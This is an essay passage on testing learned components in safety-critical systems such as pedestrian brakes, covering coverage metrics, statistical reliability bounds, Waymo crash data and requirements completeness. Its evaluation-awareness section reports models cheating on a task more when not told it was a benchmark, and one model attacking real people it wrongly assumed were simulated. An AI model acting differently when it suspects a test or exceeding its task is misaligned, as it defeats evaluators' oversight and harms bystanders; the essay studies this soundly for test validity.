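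Such tests detect only inconsistency, so a network that never draws any boxes passes the mirror test every time. The tester also has to choose changes that preserve the correct answer, since a pedestrian eventually disappears as an image gets darker. Berthier and colleagues' testing tool handles this by checking only local robustness, which means making small pixel changes to images that the network already classifies correctly. But these may not be the changes that matter on a road. Ashmore and colleagues consider robustness to changes in weather more meaningful for a car than robustness to changes in contrast. Marijan and Gotlieb add that good relations are laborious to write and that one tool's blurred and rescaled road images were not realistic enough for testing real systems.

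Another substitute for an oracle is a second system that does the same job. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Kexin Pei and colleagues, describes a tool that takes three networks trained for the same task and alters an input until they disagree. In the driving experiment, the networks predicted steering angles from camera images, and all three had seemed nearly perfect, with a mean squared error below 0.001. The researchers picked 2,000 test images at random and allowed the tool only to brighten or darken each image evenly. It produced a disagreement for 1,720 to 1,930 of them, depending on the network under test.

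This is a high failure rate for a change that every driver meets at the entrance to a tunnel, and it shows that the low average error had established little. However, a disagreement does not show which network is wrong, and a small difference in steering may be harmless. The tool also misses mistakes that all three networks share, which are quite likely when the networks learned from the same images.

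### Neuron coverage and its critics

Pei and colleagues also wanted a measure of how thorough a set of tests is. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code in all 15 networks they studied, so they proposed neuron coverage instead, with a threshold t for counting a neuron as active:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed t at least once) / (all neurons)

With outputs scaled from 0 to 1 and t set to 0.75, the same ten inputs covered at most 34 per cent of the neurons in any network, and under 4 per cent in the driving networks, so the new measure at least left room for further tests to raise coverage.

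Starting from 12 images, the tool reached full neuron coverage of the driving networks in about 12 seconds, excluding the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. Twelve road scenes cannot represent all the roads a car will meet, so full coverage is a poor reason to stop testing.

Several critics found that higher coverage does not reliably expose more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier tools probably succeeded because they searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to fool the network. These are so common that a search will find them whatever the coverage. In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues modified existing attack algorithms by adding a term that increased coverage. The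 resulting test sets exposed fewer defects, and their inputs were less natural.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, likewise found coverage-driven tools less effective than gradient-based ones, which calculate directly which changes to the input will raise the error. However, retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tools had found. This is slight evidence in favour of coverage, since the two approaches seem to find partly different faults.

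Researchers have also tried to fix the measure itself. Neural Coverage (NLC), a well-regarded version from 2023, drops the threshold and measures how much neurons' outputs vary, individually and together, across the tests. But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

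Counting only tests that raise the score, as NLC's designers had suggested, makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on real networks, reordering the tests lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot know what score would be enough.

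*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large experiment, applied seven coverage measures to five language models on four tasks. It compared inputs altered to cause errors with inputs that merely contained noise. If coverage tracked faults, the first group should raise it much more, but the difference was 0.32 per cent. Coverage was a better indicator of variety, rising with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests produced slightly more errors, an increase the paper gives as 3.35 per cent in one place and 4.56 per cent in another.

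Coverage measures seem to respond to new inputs whether or not the network gets them wrong. Low coverage may be a useful warning that a test set is narrow, but I see no basis in these results for treating high coverage as evidence of correctness.

### Searching a simulator for failures

A mature driving system rarely fails, so testing it on random scenarios reveals few failures. In *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024) instead search for failures with the cross-entropy method. The method draws a batch of scenarios at random, scores each one, keeps the most dangerous, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those.

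For the pedestrian brake, a scenario might consist of the pedestrian's walking speed and the moment they step onto the road, and the score might be how close the car comes to them. Suppose the first 1,000 scenarios have an average walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, and the 100 closest calls average 2.1. The next batch then moves towards the faster walkers:

new average = α × 2.1 + (1 − α) × 1.4

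The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the search moves. With α = 0.7, the new average is 1.89. The search stops when the cut-off score for the most dangerous group has not changed for several rounds.

The simulator also provides a much better oracle than a photograph does, because it records whether the car hit anyone. Litton and colleagues train a classifier on the good and bad runs to judge new behaviour during testing or in operation, but that classifier is also a learned component that needs testing.

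The share of failures in such a search differs from the failure rate on the road because the search is designed to favour dangerous scenarios. Testers can correct for this by weighting each scenario by its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability of being drawn in the search, but they cannot correct for what the simulator leaves out. A search that finds no failures may also have settled on one cluster of near misses and overlooked a worse cluster elsewhere.

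### Recorded images and closed loops

An offline test runs the component on recorded data, and its answers have no effect on what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the answers control a real or simulated vehicle, which changes the following inputs. (Zhang and colleagues also use "online testing" for tests after deployment, such as comparing two versions on live users.)

Offline tests can make a component look better than it is. Suppose a steering network holds the car's heading 1 degree too far to the right. On recorded video this is a small, constant error, because a human driver kept the real car in its lane. In a closed loop, where the network steers the car, a car travelling at 20 metres per second drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. The camera soon shows the road from the verge, a view the training images may not include.

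Per-frame miss rates can also make a network look worse than it is. Missing a pedestrian in one frame does little harm if the network detects them a tenth of a second later. If it missed 7 per cent of frames independently, the probability of missing five given frames in a row would be less than two in a million. But a dark coat that hides someone in one frame will usually hide them in the next, so the real probability could be far higher, and only tests on whole sequences can measure it.

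ACAS Xu provides evidence of both effects. Julian and colleagues' first network looked worse when compared with the table than it did in simulated encounters. Their later networks' advice contained extra reversals, which comparing single situations could not have revealed.

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), which collects studies of more than 4,700 practitioners, reports that practitioners find tests of individual models insufficient but have no systematic way to test the whole system. Many want to test in production because their offline data may not match real use. Testing an emergency brake that way would put pedestrians at risk, so developers rely on simulators and test tracks first.

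### What a test result takes for granted

A test result is only as reliable as its oracle, the source that decides whether each output is correct. If the people who label the test images get 1 in 100 wrong, a perfect network will score about 99 per cent, and a network that has learned to copy their mistakes may score higher. A simulator avoids labelling errors, but its programmers still decide what counts as a failure, and they might pass a vehicle that stops only a few centimetres short of a pedestrian.

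Test conditions also have to resemble the conditions of use. Zhang and colleagues warn that test data usually do not fully represent future data, and showing that test data cover the operating conditions is itself a substantial problem.

Finally, the component has to behave in use as it did in the test. Engineers could long assume this of learned components, but general-purpose AI models have made it doubtful, because they can read their instructions and reason about why someone is giving them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which the system's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Awareness does not invalidate a test if the model is also invariant.

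The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or whether it then acted differently.

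Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring behaviour. Investigators examined the model's internal states, and an automated judge marked the transcripts in which the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge marked 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to cheema, who objects that Anthropic did not disclose how the choices changed.

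peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a change directly. The experiment gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task on which it could cheat, with or without an opening line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice used a single environment and calls the work very tentative. Still, anyone who had seen only the 7 per cent would have thought the model far more honest than it was without the warning.

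Models can mistake real targets for simulated ones. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test.

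Ordinary perception networks do not change their behavior because they are being tested. A pedestrian detector with frozen weights turns pixel values into boxes. It receives no information about the purpose of the drive, and it was trained only to match its boxes to the labels. The same pixels produce the same boxes on a test bench and on a road. The detector may well perform differently in a simulator, but that is because simulated pedestrians look different from real ones, and engineers can measure and reduce that difference. If a developer let a general-purpose model interpret the camera images and decide when to brake, more realistic images would not be enough, because the model might still infer from other cues that it was being tested and behave differently.

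## How much testing would be enough?

Even if the oracle is reliable, the tests are a random sample of real use, and the component behaves the same way in testing as in use, testers still have to decide when to stop. That depends on how rare failures must be, and demonstrating the failure rates that safety engineers often require would take more testing than anyone can do.

### The bound for a clean record

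A frozen network's answers are fixed, so chance enters only through which situation comes next. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the probability of failure p by adding up how often each wrongly handled input occurs in use:

p = Σ O(x), over all inputs x where N(x) ≠ f(x)

Here O(x) is the probability that input x occurs, N(x) is the network's output and f(x) is the correct output. If 1 in 50,000 pedestrians carries a large umbrella and the network misses all of them, p is at least 1 in 50,000.

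Now suppose testers run n independent tests and all of them pass. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so a clean record has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were above 3/n, a failure-free record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance, so statisticians say that p is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This means that the method wrongly clears an inadequate component at most 1 time in 20, not that this particular component has a 95 per cent chance of being adequate.

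A demand is an occasion on which the component has to act. To show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands, testers need about 300,000 tests without a failure. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, they need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 342 years to log that many hours.

A camera that records ten frames per second collects 300,000 frames in a little over eight hours, but those frames might show only a few hundred different pedestrians. The sample size in the bound is the number of independent encounters, not the number of frames.

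### After a failure

If some tests fail, the upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of getting the observed number of failures or fewer is 5 per cent.

| Failures in n tests | Upper limit on p | Tests needed to show p below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 775,000 |

One failure therefore raises the limit by 58 per cent. Running another 174,000 tests after a failure, and accepting the component if they all pass, gives it a second chance. A component with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5, so testers should choose the stopping rule before they start.

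Developers usually try to fix a failure, which for a network means retraining it. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the new network may fail on inputs that the old one handled. Strictly, the count of passed tests returns to zero, because the earlier tests were of a different function.

Developers can run recorded images through the new network with little effort, and the results are valid as long as nobody used those images to train or choose it. That condition is easy to break. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that each fail exactly 1 time in 100,000, and runs 300,000 fresh tests on each. The probability that at least one version passes every test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the team reports only that version, the claim of 95 per cent confidence is invalid. Road tests are harder to reuse than recorded images, because a new version would have steered or braked differently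 and met different situations.

### Ultra-high reliability

Two 1993 papers on ordinary software explained why testing cannot establish the failure rates that aviation requires of its most critical functions.

Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the test times are impossibly long for failure rates around one in a billion hours. They also rejected a popular alternative, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, modest reliability in each would give very high reliability overall. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and checking that the versions are independent at these rates would take as much testing as checking the whole system.

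Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a good record should give. Suppose a system has a constant but unknown failure rate λ, and the assessor starts with no reason to favour any value. After t hours without a failure, the weight on each value of λ is proportional to e^(−λt). Averaging over these weights, the probability of surviving another s hours is

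t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half. Ten million hours of operation without failure justify only even odds of another ten million. Anyone claiming a billion hours on that record has to get most of their confidence from other sources.

Aviation gets its confidence in flight software from the traces, reviews and tests that DO-178C requires, not from 3 billion hours of testing. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for flight software deliberately avoid assigning it a failure probability. Numerical targets apply only to hardware.

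This solution is much weaker for a network, because the traces and reviews reveal little about what it has learned. Bensalem and colleagues think ultra-high reliability is possible for conventional software because it has specifications, but unlikely for learned models. Assessors of conventional software can sometimes argue that a program may contain no faults, which the literature calls "possible perfection". That argument is hard to make for a network, because anyone who looks for failures soon finds some.

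### Miles without a driver

Road safety has more lenient targets and far more data. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat the US death rate, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

| What the fleet has to show about deaths | Miles | Time |
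|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if there are no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Its own death rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row applies the 3/n bound again, counting miles instead of tests. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need more than test driving to show that the cars were safe before releasing them.

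Ten years later, one fleet has nearly reached the first of these distances. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven 271 million miles without a human driver. The company's previous update, which gives more detail, covers the 220.6 million such miles driven by March 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below follow from its published rates and differences, and include crashes that were other people's fault.

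| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% |

There have been enough injury crashes and airbag crashes to rule out luck. The comparison with human drivers is less certain than the counts, because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 73 per cent lower than the human rate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, matched the human figures to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location. They could not match them by time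 of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night.

An independent study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Other fleets are harder to study because US companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains.

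Luck alone also does not explain three serious crashes instead of 50, because the upper limit for three observed events is 7.75. According to Waymo, the September update puts the reduction at 95 per cent, or 55 fewer crashes, which again implies about three serious crashes.

The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, where it had none in 5.4 million miles. But at the human rate, only 1.2 such crashes would be expected over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 29 per cent chance of having none. In Austin that chance is 7 per cent.

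Deaths remain unsettled. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and three crashes are too few to separate. Even if nobody had died in 271 million miles, the upper limit would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A single death would raise it to 1.75. (The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so it is only a rough comparison for a city taxi.)

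The remaining distance depends on how much safer the cars are. If they cut deaths by 80 per cent, about 580 million miles would give an 87 per cent chance of showing that their death rate is below the human rate. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between its June and September updates. At that pace, it would reach 580 million in early 2028. If the cars cut deaths by only 20 per cent, Waymo would need 11 billion miles.

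The record is also limited to the conditions in which the cars drove. The human comparison leaves out motorways, and none of these cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also pointed out that the cars keep to city roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo regularly updates its software, so the total combines many versions. The record is therefore good evidence that the company's way of developing and operating cars makes them safe, but weaker evidence that the next update will be safe.

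None of these figures gives the error rate of a network inside the car. Six injured pedestrians in 220.6 million miles could mean that the camera network almost never misses anyone, or that it misses people fairly often and the lidar detects them.

### From a system target to a component target

Before they have a fleet, developers need to know what error rate to require of a network. Pai's 2025 paper works through an example from aviation, in which a system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots if they are about to enter a restricted area. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a failed warning is classified as "minor", which allows one failure in 1,000 flight hours.

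An earlier safety analysis had divided this allowance among the possible causes and assigned 4 in 10,000 flights to signs that the network misses. An average flight passes two signs, so the network may miss at most 2 in 10,000 signs.

The network sees 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore takes 7 misses to lose the sign. If the network misses it in each image with probability m, and the images are independent, the probability of losing the sign is

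Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when m is 0.124. Pai rounds this down and requires the network to miss the sign in no more than 10 per cent of images. At that rate the formula gives about 5 lost signs in 100,000, so a network that is right only 90 per cent of the time appears to be good enough.

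Pai also calculates how many test images it takes to measure the miss rate accurately enough. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable measurement error and δ is the probability of exceeding it. With ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and δ at 0.001, the answer is 26,393 independent images. This is a pessimistic figure because the inequality assumes nothing about the data.

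The weak point is the assumption that the 12 images are independent. It fails for the same reason as with the dark coat in consecutive video frames, as Pai accepts. Suppose 1 sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per image, too little to notice in a test, but the system loses at least 1 sign in 1,000, five times the limit. In the extreme case, where the network detects a sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10 per cent miss rate per image means losing 10 per cent of signs.

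Pai answers that the formula is for setting requirements and cannot show that a network meets them. Developers have to check each requirement, including the original limit of 2 lost signs in 10,000, with realistic sequences of images. By the 3/n bound, checking that limit takes 15,000 approaches to different signs without losing one. This is a lot of taxiing, but it is feasible because the target is modest, which is acceptable because a pilot is watching. The example also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

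### Is the gap impossible to bridge?

The National Academies committee compares ImageNet scores with the failure rates of critical subsystems and calls the gap between 95 and 99.99999999 per cent "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The second figure has one nine too many, since a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to 99.9999999 per cent. The committee's chair, George Pappas, gives the correct number in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*.

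The claim could mean that nobody can show a network to be that reliable, or that no network can be that reliable. The first reading is correct for any network that developers can judge only by testing, because of the 3/n bound, but not for a small network whose inputs they can check exhaustively or cover with a proof.

The second is harder to establish, since a network could in principle be extremely reliable without anyone being able to confirm it. But the committee gives a good reason to doubt such reliability, which is that training minimises the average error, so a situation that makes up a millionth of the data has almost no influence on the weights. It concludes that learned components fall short because they discount rare events, and recommends setting accuracy targets and collecting data for each scenario separately.

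More data of the same kind would reduce the error only slowly. The committee notes that accuracy often improves with data according to a regular scaling law. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, halving it takes four times the data, and reducing it from 5 per cent to one in a billion takes 2.5 × 10¹⁵ times as much. Part of the error may not shrink at all. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish the Bayes error, which remains for even the best possible classifier because the images are ambiguous or people disagree about the labels.

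Still, few systems need one-in-a-billion accuracy on a single image. By Pai's formula, a network that misses the sign in 2 per cent of images would miss fewer than one sign in a billion altogether, although a few faded signs would be enough to push the rate above that. The word "alone" also matters, because the committee expects perception to remain uncertain and wants designers to build systems that allow for this, for example by slowing down when the camera cannot identify an object.

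### Ways to need fewer tests

Assessors usually have some information before testing begins, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the approach in 2011, and later researchers applied it to road tests of self-driving cars. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a starting probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. The conservative version requires only one or two statements about the failure rate, then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits them.

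For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent confident, from the way a component was developed, that it fails on no more than 1 in a million demands. The requirement is 1 in 100,000. In the worst case that fits this belief, a good component fails exactly 1 time in a million and a bad one fails only just more often than 1 time in 100,000, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n clean tests, the confidence that the component meets the requirement is

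0.9(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ]

This reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 83,000 tests, compared with 300,000 under the simple bound. An assessor who begins with only 50 per cent confidence needs 327,000 tests, so the prior evidence doesn't reduce the testing needed. An assessor who begins with 95 per cent confidence needs no tests, so a generous assessor can decide the result in advance.

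Prior confidence is hard to justify for a pedestrian detector, because it has no specification and its predecessors had different weights. ACAS Xu is a better candidate, since developers can compare the network with its whole table. Even there, the method would not make the most demanding targets practical to test. An assessor with the same 90 per cent belief, scaled down to a target of one failure in a billion hours, would still need about 830 million hours without a failure.

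Importance sampling saves tests by combining a search for dangerous situations with the weighting described earlier. Suppose that in 1 of 100,000 encounters a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in the dark, that the car hits 1 in 10 of these people, and that it never hits anyone else. Random testing would produce one collision per million runs, so it would take about 100 million runs to observe 100. A simulator can instead run 1,000 encounters of exactly this kind and also record about 100 collisions. Multiplying by how often the situation occurs gives the rate in normal traffic:

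(100 / 1,000) × (1 / 100,000) = 1 in a million

In 2020, researchers from MIT, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania developed a more general method, neural bridge sampling, which simultaneously searches for dangerous situations and estimates how often they occur. They proposed it as a common reference for regulators and industry, according to VentureBeat's *AI researchers devise failure detection method for safety-critical machine learning*.

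Importance sampling needs fewer simulated runs, but it relies on knowledge from outside the simulator. If the pedestrian steps out in 1 of 20,000 encounters instead of the assumed 1 in 100,000, the true collision rate is five times the estimate. When the failure rate is one in a billion, even a small flaw in how the simulator draws a dark coat could cause an error larger than the rate itself. Importance sampling is therefore more convincing for comparing two versions of a brake than for certifying an extremely low failure rate.

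The remaining reply is to set the target for the whole system and let designers decide how to meet it. The National Academies committee describes a component's accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of more data, the errors that remain, and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the design. System targets can also be much more lenient than one failure in a billion hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is about one death in 3 million hours of driving. A fleet can drive enough hours to test such a target. But most of Waymo's evidence came from carrying passengers without a driver, and a developer has to decide whether to allow that before it has the evidence.

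## What does logical completeness mean for a learned component?

Logical completeness concerns whether anyone has decided what a component should do in every situation it can meet. A failure rate does not show this, because it measures only how often the component goes wrong. The term has a settled definition for written requirements but not for learned components. For a learned component, it can reasonably mean that every situation in the declared domain has a defined acceptable response, that developers have shown the component gives this response, and that the system recognises and handles every situation outside the domain.

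### Completeness of requirements

*Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) treats each requirement as a trigger paired with an output. It defines a set of requirements as logically complete if the triggers joined by "or" form a tautology, meaning that at least one of them is true whatever happens. For example, if one requirement applies when an input is greater than 5, another has to apply when it is 5 or less, and a third when no input arrives.

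In general, suppose the requirements are n rows of the form "if Cᵢ holds, respond with Rᵢ", and D is the set of possible inputs. The rows are complete if at least one condition holds for every input:

for every x in D: C₁(x) or C₂(x) or … or Cₙ(x)

They are consistent if no two conditions that hold together demand different responses:

for every x in D: if Cᵢ(x) and Cⱼ(x), then Rᵢ = Rⱼ

*Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) sets out criteria for finding errors in requirements, with an emphasis on robustness and lack of ambiguity.

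The software engineer David Parnas promoted writing requirements as tables, where gaps and overlaps are easier to see than in prose. In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw present a technique for one such notation that automatically finds missing cases and nondeterminism, where a table allows different responses to the same input.

### A brake with a missing row

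Suppose an emergency brake works from two readings: the radar's estimate of the time to collision, and whether the camera network detects a pedestrian.

| Row | Time to collision | Pedestrian detected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 4 seconds | Yes | Brake |
| 2 | Below 4 seconds | No | Do not brake |
| 3 | 4 seconds or more | Yes or no | Do not brake |

The table covers every number, because every number is either below 4 or not. But if the radar cable comes loose there is no number, and no row applies. What the car does then depends on how the code happens to be written. Many languages represent a missing number by a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and checking whether NaN is below 4 returns "false". Code that brakes when the time is below 4 seconds, and otherwise carries on, will therefore keep driving as if the road were empty.

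*Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* describes how software can find such gaps before anyone has written the code for the brake. The method uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. An engineer can use the solver to look for an input that makes all three rows false. It will return "no reading", but only if someone has declared that the radar can fail to report. If the engineers declared the time to collision as an ordinary number, the solver will find nothing wrong with the table.

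To repair the table, the engineers have to decide how long a silence counts as a fault. Jaffe and Leveson point out that a requirement about missing input is itself incomplete unless it fixes both ends of the waiting period, because otherwise nobody knows when to start counting. In this version, the period starts at the last reading and lasts 0.3 seconds:

| Row | Latest radar and camera readings | Time to collision | Pedestrian detected | Response |
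|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both less than 0.3 seconds old | Below 4 seconds | Yes | Brake |
| 2 | Both less than 0.3 seconds old | Below 4 seconds | No | Do not brake |
| 3 | Both less than 0.3 seconds old | 4 seconds or more | Yes or no | Do not brake |
| 4 | Either one missing or older | Any | Any | Warn the driver and switch off automatic braking |

At start-up, row 4 applies until the first readings arrive. A radar that finds an empty road has to report "nothing ahead", which counts as row 3, instead of staying silent.

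The table can become inconsistent just as easily. The brake that Borg and colleagues built ignores detections in images unlike its training data. If someone adds a fifth row that says "if the image is unusual, do not brake", it contradicts row 1 whenever the network detects a pedestrian in an unusual image. The engineers would have to limit row 1 to images that are not unusual, and the new row to fresh readings.

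### Gaps that the check misses

Row 4 covers a sensor that stops sending readings, but not one that sends wrong readings. Jaffe and Leveson describe a steel plant that restarted a furnace after repairs. The power supply of a digital thermometer had burned out, so it kept registering zero degrees, and the controller ordered full power. After four hours the furnace had burned out. Every reading had arrived, and zero was plausible for a cold start. The furnace should have reached its operating temperature within an hour, but no requirement covered this expectation. Jaffe and Leveson want engineers to state, for each output that should have a detectable effect, when the effect should appear and what to do if it does not. For the brake, this means specifying a response for when the car brakes and its speed does not fall.

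A component also needs a response to more input than it can handle. An Australian bank reportedly lost a great deal of money when its central computer could not keep up and its cash machines paid out whether or not customers had the funds. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, mentions a robotaxi case from December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. The company halted operations for the day. The sudden, widespread demand for help seems to have overwhelmed the remote staff who assist the cars. Stopping and asking for help may be a poor response when a whole fleet does it at once, even if it is a good one for a single car.

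The tautology test is also easier to pass than it sounds. The rule "If a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, brake; otherwise, do not" passes with two rows. Jaffe and Leveson acknowledge this weakness. The test becomes useful when engineers write down what they assume about ranges, timing and load, because each assumption then needs a row for the case where it is false. Leveson later reported that a mid-1980s list of 26 criteria for finding such omissions had grown to more than 60. Trials on American and Japanese spacecraft systems suggested that the criteria were useful, and engineers have used them as checklists on real projects.

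All of this concerns what Jaffe and Leveson call internal completeness, meaning that a document contains the answers to any questions that arise from its contents. External completeness means that it includes everything the application needs, which no one can establish from the document alone. For instance, no one can tell from an autopilot's requirements whether it should also control the throttle. The train door rule described earlier, "Open when stopped, closed when moving", has no internal gap, but it is dangerous when a train stops in a tunnel because it does not mention platforms.

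### Other things that can be complete

People also use "complete" for other parts of the work:

| What is complete | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A dataset | It contains examples of every kind of situation that matters |
| A proof tool | Given enough time, it settles every question of its kind |
| A logical calculus | Its rules can derive every statement that follows from the premises |
| A safety argument | It deals with every way in which the system could cause harm |

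Completeness in one row does not imply completeness in another. A complete proof tool can correctly prove that a useless network is robust, and developers can train a poor network on excellent data.

Completeness is hard to define for training data. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, asked how anyone would know that training data are complete, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still lists defining completeness among the major limitations of traditional testing. For safety arguments, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) asks developers to understand every way a learned component could contribute to a hazardous event. It suggests a checklist of typical requirements but calls for experts to review whether the list is sufficient.

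Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not rule out verifying a frozen network, though the logical sense of completeness sometimes causes confusion about this. Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list settles every statement of arithmetic. A frozen network's inputs are fixed-length lists of numbers with limited precision, so there are finitely many, and a computer with unlimited time could check each one against a formal property. The obstacles are the time this would take and, for many tasks, the lack of a property to check.

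### A network has no missing rows

The formula max(0, Wx + b) gives a result for any list of numbers of the right length, so a pedestrian detector produces an output for a photograph of food as well as for one of a street. In the notation used for the brake, the network is a single row: if an image arrives, return N(x). This row covers every image and, with frozen weights, never gives two different outputs for the same one, so the network passes both checks, as would a network with random weights.

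The specification of a learned component has gaps. A million labelled images define the right output only for those images, and almost everything a car will record tomorrow is outside that set.

A bus may have a life-size photograph of a woman on its side. If neither the labels nor the written requirements cover posters, nobody has decided whether the network should draw a box around her. In hand-written software, people sometimes discover a forgotten case because the program stops with an error or a reviewer notices a missing branch. The network, however, gives an ordinary-looking answer, possibly with a high score.

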